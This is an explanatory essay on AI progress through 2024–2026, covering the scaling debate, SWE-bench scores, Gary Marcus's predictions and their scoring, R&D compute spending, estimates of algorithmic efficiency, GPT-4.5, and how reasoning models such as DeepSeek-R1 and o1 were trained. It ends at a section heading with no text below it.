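The sceptic's first argument is that developers will run out of high-quality text in 2024. By the sceptic's reading of the scaling laws, a model able to write a scientific paper reliably would need about 10^35 operations of training compute, one to ten billion times as much as the largest models of 2023 used. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, and developers use extra compute most efficiently by increasing both by the same factor. Ten billion times the compute would therefore require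 100,000 times as much text. The believer replies that models could produce their own training material. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Patel he did not expect data to be an obstacle, but he would not give details.

By December 2024 this argument looked partly right. Marcus pointed out that in the previous two months many people in the industry had said pure scaling was running out. But AI abilities had improved faster than in 2023, so a shortage of text could hold back pretraining without holding back AI as a whole. The sceptic's estimate of 10^35 operations now looks much too high. By the end of 2025 AI systems had outscored the human experts on RE-Bench's machine-learning research problems, and nobody had trained a model with anything close to that much compute. Solving a set problem is easier than writing a paper, but the estimate was meant to cover the abilities needed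 to automate AI research.

The sceptic's second argument is that Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times as much compute as GPT-4 and got almost the same benchmark scores. The believer replies that Google had not yet caught up with OpenAI's methods. Comparing two models from different companies cannot settle this, because their methods differ as well as their compute.

A fivefold increase is also much smaller than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which the believer puts at a hundredfold. Scaling laws work in multiples, so it is only about a third of that step (log 5 / log 100 = 0.35). GPT-4's high MMLU score also left little room for a better model to score higher. By late September 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was well above GPT-4 on the ECI, so models had not reached a limit when their scores were similar in December 2023.

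### Scores on SWE-bench

The sceptic also doubts that benchmark scores measure intelligence. Many MMLU questions, such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born, mainly test memory. On SWE-bench, which tests longer practical work, GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the tasks and Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

Each SWE-bench task is a real problem from an open-source Python project. The model gets the code as it was before programmers fixed the problem and has to change it to pass the tests that came with their fix. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a smaller set of tasks that people had checked, meant to give more reliable results.

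| Date | System | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Original | 1.7% |
| 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 4.8% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Verified | 49% |
| End of 2024 | Best before o3 | Verified | 55.0% |
| December 2024 | o3, announced but not released | Verified | 71.7% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 97.0% |

The first two scores are not directly comparable with the rest. The checked version is probably easier, because an unclear task or a faulty test can make a good solution fail. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run programs. Anthropic tried several ways for Claude to edit a file and found it most reliable to have the model give the exact old text and its replacement. The edit goes through only if the old text occurs exactly once. Otherwise the model gets an error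 message and can try again.

*Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% with Anthropic's own scaffold, beating the previous record of 45%. *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, lists the same model at 38.0% in a single run, which is still about eight times Claude 2's score. An easier test and better scaffolds are unlikely to fully explain a rise that large.

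In December 2023 the sceptic was right that models could barely do this work. A year later the best of them could do about half of it, or more if o3 counts. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. Recent models may have seen some of the published fixes in their training data, so 97.0% may overstate their skill on new problems. Even so, low scores on a hard benchmark were a poor reason to expect a plateau in 2024.

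### Whether reinforcement learning could add ability

The sceptic's last major argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The sceptic says reinforcement learning could bring out abilities a model already had, but nobody had shown that it could add new ones. It had worked for the board game Go because the program could tell whether it had won. New reasoning has no such test, and searching through possible lines of thought would take an enormous amount of compute.

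The believer answers that the method becomes practical once a model is sometimes right. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100), which training can then reward. If it succeeded once in a million attempts, the chance would be only 0.01%, and there would almost never be a success to reward. As training raises the success rate from 1% to 10% and then 90%, the developer can move on to harder problems that the improved model can sometimes solve. The believer adds that models need not judge their own work perfectly, because checking an answer is easier than finding one.

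This was the most accurate argument in the debate. OpenAI trained o1 largely by reinforcement learning, and o1 far outscored GPT-4o on the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics problems. The sceptic was also right about judging answers, since the clearest gains have come where computers can check the results.

Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The distinction matters for forecasting, though users may not care how a model went from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to solving it 90 times. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, progress will stop once models can reliably do everything they could already do occasionally.

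Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, better methods and better hardware would lead by 2040 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. It is too early to judge that forecast. He also reported that almost all the researchers he spoke to at the big AI companies were confident that models could learn from their own output, though they could not tell him why. With hindsight, their confidence was useful evidence about 2024, although the sceptic dismissed such confidence as coming from people with a financial or emotional interest.

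### Marcus's seven predictions

On 10 March 2024 Marcus summarised his expectations for the year in seven short predictions. He gave reasons for several of them in *It's been a big year, GPT-4!*, an essay for the first anniversary of GPT-4's release. He argued that OpenAI had no large "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, and that price wars would follow as others caught up. He also wrote that models still made things up, and that large models cost so much that it was unclear whether anyone would make a profit.

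At the end of the year, Marcus judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money". His one reservation was "a possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but had not released or opened to wide scrutiny.

Marcus later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where many AI researchers write, to critique the predictions. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better described what had happened. He then gave each prediction a score from 0 to 1.

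| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's score | Habryka's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20 models, from over 10 companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | The arrival of reasoning models |
| Price wars | 1 | Strong price competition |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Plausible, but the leading companies stayed the same |
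| No robust solution to hallucinations (confident false statements) | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Among the fastest adoptions in American history |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Large profits, especially at the chip maker Nvidia |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought 4 would also be defensible and 5 a stretch. Marcus called the critique uncharitable.

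Habryka's method usefully denies credit to a vague prediction if its opposite fits just as well, but its weakness is that the scorer chooses the opposite. Marcus had predicted modest *lasting* corporate adoption. Habryka's alternative was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest in American history, which leaves out everything in between. His evidence was that every company was trying to adopt AI, but Marcus replied that trials do not count. A score of 0 seems too harsh. The two also counted different profits. Marcus left out chip makers when he scored himself, but most of the remaining companies lost money, so there was hardly any profit to split 7 to 10 ways.

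Marcus predicted that there would be 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level by the end of the year. He said in his defence that there were only about two when he made the prediction, but *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) had listed four new models near or above that level, from four different companies, two days earlier. With GPT-4 itself that made five, so his forecast was cautious. It was also too low by Habryka's count, although Habryka counted models by training compute, which is an imperfect guide to ability.

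### GPT-5 and the meaning of "massive advance"

Marcus's prediction of no massive advance matters most for comparing 2023 with 2024. Whether it was right depends on how we read the words "no GPT-5", which he put in brackets. If they define what he meant by a massive advance, he was right, because OpenAI released no model of that name in 2024. If they are only an example, reasoning models could count as another massive advance. Under the first reading, the prediction would have been much harder to defend if OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5", even though AI's abilities would have been the same.

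Marcus deserves more credit for the narrow prediction than Habryka gave him. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before 2025 at 76%, so his prediction went against the majority view. His claim was also mainly about GPT-5's timing, not its quality. In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, Marcus had guaranteed that the model would "totally eclipse GPT-4", although he expected it to keep making foolish errors and inventing facts.

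The broader prediction is hard to reconcile with the measurements. The top ECI score rose more in 2024 than in 2023, so if GPT-4 was a massive advance, it is hard to deny that 2024 brought one too. The dispute over o3 doesn't affect this comparison, because the 2024 rise is measured up to o1, which OpenAI released that December.

Marcus's better defence is that the gains were narrow. In his forecasts for 2025, he described a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap across the board. By contrast, he thought models like o1 were only slightly better than GPT-4 outside fields where developers could generate good training data. The index leans towards mathematics and programming, so its results don't rule out the possibility that the gains were narrow.

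A reader of the exchange suggested that Marcus could have avoided most of the argument by predicting that no model released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as broadly as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through larger-scale pretraining. That prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, but the reader thought few well-informed people would have disagreed with it at the time.

Two people discussing *2023 in AI predictions* made precise, conflicting forecasts about a puzzle in which a model fills a four-by-four grid with letters according to certain rules. One gave a 70% chance that an AI agent would solve it by the end of 2024. The other expected the best model to fail on more than half of a set of eight such puzzles, seven of them kept private so that developers could not train on them. This second forecaster said in advance that, if wrong, they would conclude AI was moving perhaps 1.6 times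 as fast in the short term as they had thought.

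## How research spending turns into more capable systems

Ben Wood was right that large technology companies would keep spending on AI in 2024. But this money improves AI systems only after it has paid for chips, data centres, experiments and training runs, all of which take time.

### From investment to a released model

Companies invested $252.3 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). Private investment grew by 44.5% and mergers and acquisitions by 12.1%. The report also gives a growth rate of 26%, which seems to refer to total investment and would put the 2023 total at about $200 billion. Funding for generative AI rose to $33.9 billion. CFO Leadership's *AI Investment* puts the increase at nearly 19%, but it would be about 35% if measured from the $25.2 billion Stanford originally reported for 2023. Stanford has probably revised that figure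 to about $28.5 billion.

Only a small part of this money pays for training the most capable models. OpenAI's spending is the best documented. In 2024 the company owned few chips and rented computing power in Microsoft's data centres. Epoch AI estimated its spending from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for compute to answer users and $1 billion for research compute, which was 2024's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $5 billion on research and development altogether.

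Epoch then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of its research and development spending. Most of the $500 million went on GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025. Epoch thinks that run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives about $390 million.

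The other $4.5 billion paid for work that customers never see directly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, producing synthetic training data, basic research and models that a company never releases. Developers test an idea on small models first because a mistake in the final run could waste months. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run.

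The 10% share is a rough estimate. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter's spending is a projection. If OpenAI spread its research compute over four years instead of two, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7%. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs probably made up a larger share of the calculations than of the cost.

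Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from its rivals which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because about 40% of its final-run cost comes from a very uncertain estimate for one model.

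GPT-4.5 gives an idea of how long the whole process takes.

| Step | Approximate date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft announces its multi-billion dollar investment | January 2023 | |
| The final training run starts | May 2024 | 16 |
| The run ends | September 2024 | 4 |
| OpenAI releases the model | February 2025 | 5 |

The two training dates are Epoch's estimates, and nobody outside the companies can trace Microsoft's money to this particular run. But a delay of about two years is plausible for a model of this size, because a cloud company first has to buy the chips and build somewhere to put them. Experiments can start sooner, on chips that are already running. The money investors rushed into generative AI in 2023 could therefore improve the systems of 2024 mainly by paying for experiments and moderately sized training runs, as the very large runs came too late.

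### Effective compute

A better method can replace a bigger budget. Suppose researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a third of the training compute. The developer can train an equally good model for less money, or spend as much as before and get a model that would have taken three times the compute with the old method. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a single quantity:

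effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

The efficiency is relative to the methods of some starting year, when it equals 1.

Epoch AI estimates that the physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold between whole-numbered GPT models. A hundredfold gain in effective compute would take ln 100 / ln 15 = 1.7 years at this rate, compared with 2.9 years from growth in physical compute alone.

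Larger budgets explain only part of the fivefold growth. Spending on the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The remaining factor of about 2 must come from more operations per dollar, for example from faster chips. The two growth rates may cover slightly different models and years, so this split is approximate.

### How fast training methods improve

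The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law that separates the size of a model from the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The researchers treated better methods as if they increased N and D every year, and fitted the two yearly rates to the data. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, multiplying the two rates gives the overall gain. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

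*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures performance by scores on benchmarks instead of by predictions of text. It relates a model's ability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in compute but share methods. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

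This estimate depends heavily on k. If extra compute adds little ability, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to methods. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. Across the three families, the plausible range is from 1 (no progress in methods) to 50.

In both studies, it is also hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more money, because developers adopted new methods while their budgets were growing. Ho and colleagues assumed that everyone's methods were equally good at any given date, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

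Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. The 2024 estimate implies a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly the same period.

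The researchers attribute most of the gap to scale. When they trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. Extending the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the change from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Including the smaller improvements brings the total to a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

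On this account, one invention that became more useful as compute budgets grew explains much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions. The evidence is indirect because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the researchers had to extrapolate the curves by about five powers of ten to reach the budgets of 2023.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM as its compute grows, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A fast historical rate therefore does not guarantee that developers will improve on the methods they already use.

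Better training text may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Earlier studies had usually counted both as algorithmic progress.

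Together, the newest recipe and the newest text gave a gain of about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44. Gundlach and colleagues found the same with their own improvements, which gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, although their separate effects multiply to 21.7. Estimates that combine the reported benefits of many inventions will therefore tend to be too high.

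Small experiments can also miss gains that appear only in large models. Patel and Han point out that many improvements kept large training runs from breaking down rather than making training cheaper, and tests on small models cannot show that benefit. They also tested their models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text too.

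Epoch's newsletter gives a personal best guess of a tenfold gain a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The disagreement affects how long a hundredfold gain takes less than it might seem.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 2.9 |
| 2.1× | 10.5× | 2.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 1.7 |
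| 6× | 30× | 1.4 |
| 10× | 50× | 1.2 |

All these rows assume that physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If budgets stopped growing, a hundredfold improvement would take more than six years if methods improved 2.1-fold a year, and two years if they improved tenfold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods would also improve more slowly without budget growth, because some of the gains appear only as budgets grow.

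### The largest training runs of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year.

Growth was uneven, however. Among the 2024 models that Epoch could estimate, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 3.6 × 10^25. All three figures are less than twice GPT-4's and below the 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, which Google had announced in December 2023. At fivefold growth a year, a leading model of December 2024 would have taken about 3.5 × 10^26. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported no known model above 10^26 operations and predicted that the first would appear in 2024 or 2025; that model was Grok-3.

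Some of these estimates are circular, because Epoch inferred the compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores. In tests, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. But the figure for Llama 3.1 comes from its published size and amount of training text. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which rules out a run many times larger than GPT-4's.

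OpenAI's o1 achieved the largest gain of 2024. Epoch has no direct estimate of o1's training compute, but when it calculated OpenAI's spending, it assumed that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training added between 1% and 30% to GPT-4o's compute. On that assumption, o1 used at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the biggest rise in ability since GPT-4 seems to have come before the next big increase in compute.

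Effective compute grew far less between GPT-4 and o1 than the simple calculation predicts. Growth of fifteenfold a year would have multiplied it by 114 over those 21 months. Physical compute grew by a factor of about 1.8, and methods improving threefold a year would have contributed another factor of 6.8, for a combined factor of about 12. Yet ability rose faster in those months than in the year before GPT-4.

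The training that turned o1 into a reasoning model could account for the difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that such methods save roughly tenfold in pretraining compute. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining, so the two can be multiplied without double counting, which gives 12 × 10 = 120. The close match with 114 is partly luck, because the tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks, and GPT-4o, released seven months before o1, had less time to benefit from better pretraining methods.

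### Why each further gain costs more

In the formula C = k ln F + b, ability (C) depends on the logarithm of compute (F), so each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. With k at 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of ability, or about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If prices and methods stayed the same, a model 9 points better than GPT-4, which cost $78 million, would cost $780 million. Models 18 and 27 points better would cost $7.8 billion and $78 billion. Companies have avoided these costs only because chips and methods have improved.

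The supply of training text is another limit. If a model and its training text grow by the same factor, a fivefold annual increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, even a company with 100 times as much good text as its latest model used would run out in less than six years.

Patel and Han note that most of the newer collections they tested are selections from the same large archive of web pages. Selecting better pages produced large gains, but the archive is finite, and stricter selection leaves less text. A model trained dozens of times on the same pages learns less than it would from a larger collection of lower average quality. Models can write additional training text, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works.

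Other kinds of data might run short too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether automating most work would require millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

Ideas may also get harder to find if researchers discover the easy ones first. Steady progress would then require more and more research. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen in AI. An idea that helps large models a great deal may look unimpressive on small ones, so researchers need expensive experiments to recognise it. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The best ECI score rose at a roughly constant rate from April 2024 to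 the end of 2025, so steady progress seems to have required a growing budget, at least at OpenAI.

The historical record does not clearly show methods improving more slowly. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found it slightly faster after each date, though only the difference around 2017 was pronounced. But they did not measure how much effort that progress took. Progress can hold steady while each improvement takes more work, if companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips.

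Even a rich company cannot buy unlimited chips at once. Transformer reports an estimate that training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would take about 800,000 H100 chips running for months. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and also needed them for experiments and answering users. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, because chip capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. He thinks a hundredfold increase every three years, or almost fivefold a year, might be feasible.

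Budgets have continued to grow since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Industry-wide investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that producing chips much faster than this would require dramatic economic changes. The leading developers could still increase their compute by taking a larger share of existing chips, since most AI compute probably goes to other uses.

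### The reported slowdown and GPT-4.5

In the autumn of 2024, press reports claimed that larger pretraining runs no longer improved AI models enough to justify the cost, and some headlines declared that scaling was dead. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this a few months later, when many people found it disappointing. According to Transformer, You believes that OpenAI judged it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

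Two former OpenAI employees disputed that scaling was finished. Bob McGrew, previously its chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that pretraining "isn't dead" but was on hold while companies made cheaper gains from reasoning. Rohan Pandey, a former researcher, said people should wait for the new data centres, because building enough capacity for 100 times GPT-4's compute takes time. Both had inside knowledge, but neither published results from larger runs that outsiders could check.

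Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute differ widely. Epoch's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, three times GPT-4's figure, but Epoch inferred this from benchmark scores, a method that will underestimate any model that performs poorly for its size. Epoch's hardware estimates give a higher number. About 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at a third of their maximum speed would have performed about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, roughly ten times as many as for GPT-4. The ends of Epoch's ranges give 5 to 22 times GPT-4's compute.

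*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4.5 an ability score of 2.09, compared with 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.28 for the strongest setting of o1. On the ECI's scale, GPT-4.5 is at about 137 and o1 at about 141. OpenAI had therefore released a better model two months before GPT-4.5, and had probably used much less compute to train it. GPT-4.5 still scored higher than every other model without reasoning training in the paper's table of notable models, including the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.97.

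The formula for ability gives a more exact test of the claim that scaling had stopped working. Ten times GPT-4's compute should have added about 0.39 units, and GPT-4.5 gained 0.49, so the extra compute seems to have had about the effect that the earlier trend predicts. Two years of better methods, at 0.297 units a year, should have added nearly 0.6 more, and most of that gain is missing. However, the yearly figure partly reflects reasoning models, so it sets too high a standard for GPT-4.5, which did not have that training. Because both k and GPT-4.5's compute are so uncertain, the result does not clearly show that scaling failed.

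The disappointment makes more sense given the cost. OpenAI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on GPT-4.5, which was less capable on most tests than a model it already had. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which Epoch thinks took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and which scored about 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a new age of research from 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview*, 2025).

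### When more money is enough

A developer can expect fairly steady, moderate gains from a bigger budget if it has a method that works at larger scale, enough good text and access to the chips. If its methods are behind, it may see less improvement for the same money. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and $500 million. That was more compute than any other known training run at the time, but testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who told Transformer that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," thought xAI had partly tried to get a result by brute force.

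For spending alone to produce a sudden jump in capability, budgets would have to grow far faster than usual. A new method can produce the same jump for less money. Epoch illustrates the savings from reasoning methods with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, a model pretrained for $20 million matches it after the same $2 million of further training. This tenfold saving in pretraining equals about 1.4 years of growth in physical compute, or two years of ordinary progress in methods. When a saving that large arrives within a few months, capability rises above the earlier trend.

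The new method also lets companies scale up the further training cheaply at first. Increasing it tenfold in Epoch's example, from $2 million to $20 million, raises the total cost from $22 million to $40 million, while a tenfold increase in pretraining would raise it to $202 million. Once the further training costs about as much as the pretraining, another tenfold increase is expensive too.

Finding such a method also costs money, and funding that search is the most likely way that investment in 2023 could have contributed to the gains of late 2024. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research compute as on final training runs. It has not said how much of that went into reasoning models, so the cost of finding the method is unknown.

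## How training models to reason raised scores in late 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 but gave few details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the fullest account of such training four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). OpenAI's method may differ.

### The training loop

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. Each training step had four parts:

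1. The training software chose 32 questions with known answers or automatic tests, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic.
2. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each question, with working first and a final answer at the end.
3. A program checked each final answer. In mathematics it compared the answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the model's code on a set of test cases.
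4. The software adjusted the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the others less so.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, for about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model also earned a reward for putting its working and its answer in separately marked sections, but nobody graded the working itself or showed the model how to reason.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other 15 at the same question. If r is the attempt's reward, its "advantage" is

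A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training strengthens a rare success more. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

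R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, the American competition that the OTIS Mock AIME problems imitate, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

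R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek began training with a few thousand examples of readable working, and later added about 800,000 more examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, so the basic loop alone produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics. The extra stages mainly improved how well the model followed instructions and how much people liked its answers.

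### Why the starting model must already be capable

The method works only if the model is sometimes right, as the believer in Patel's debate argued. If the model's success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. DeepSeek used only 16 attempts, so the starting model's ability matters even more.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 100 |
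|---|---|---|
| 15% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

R1-Zero's training went through its questions only about 1.6 times. A question that the model could solve once in 10,000 attempts would therefore almost certainly have produced no success to reward, unless the model had first improved on easier questions. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) also describes training stalling when no attempt is correct. According to a theoretical analysis in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), a developer without a good enough starting model has to search by brute force, and the amount of searching required grows exponentially.

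DeepSeek-V3-Base was a good starting point because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning from those answers. The earlier spending on pretraining still mattered after the method changed, because without it the model would have produced few correct answers to reward.

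### The results of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two charts in which o1's accuracy on AIME rises smoothly, one with more reinforcement learning and the other with more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains require multiplying the compute, as in pretraining. But developers now had a way to raise scores other than training a larger model.

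OpenAI published these scores in September, three months before it released the full o1. OpenAI tested o1 at the highest setting for inference compute unless it noted otherwise.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
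| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. The post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the table, but o1 scored far higher than either.

A model can use extra inference compute to reason at greater length or to make more attempts. When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem and a separate scoring model chose among them, its score reached 93%. Voting, which takes a model's most common answer, raised GPT-4o's score by only about four points. Voting fails whenever a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, so extra attempts could not replace training the model to reason.

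A model's score can depend on how many attempts it is allowed. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a competition for school pupils. It scored 213 points under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, which placed it in the 49th percentile. When allowed 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

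### The two versions of o3

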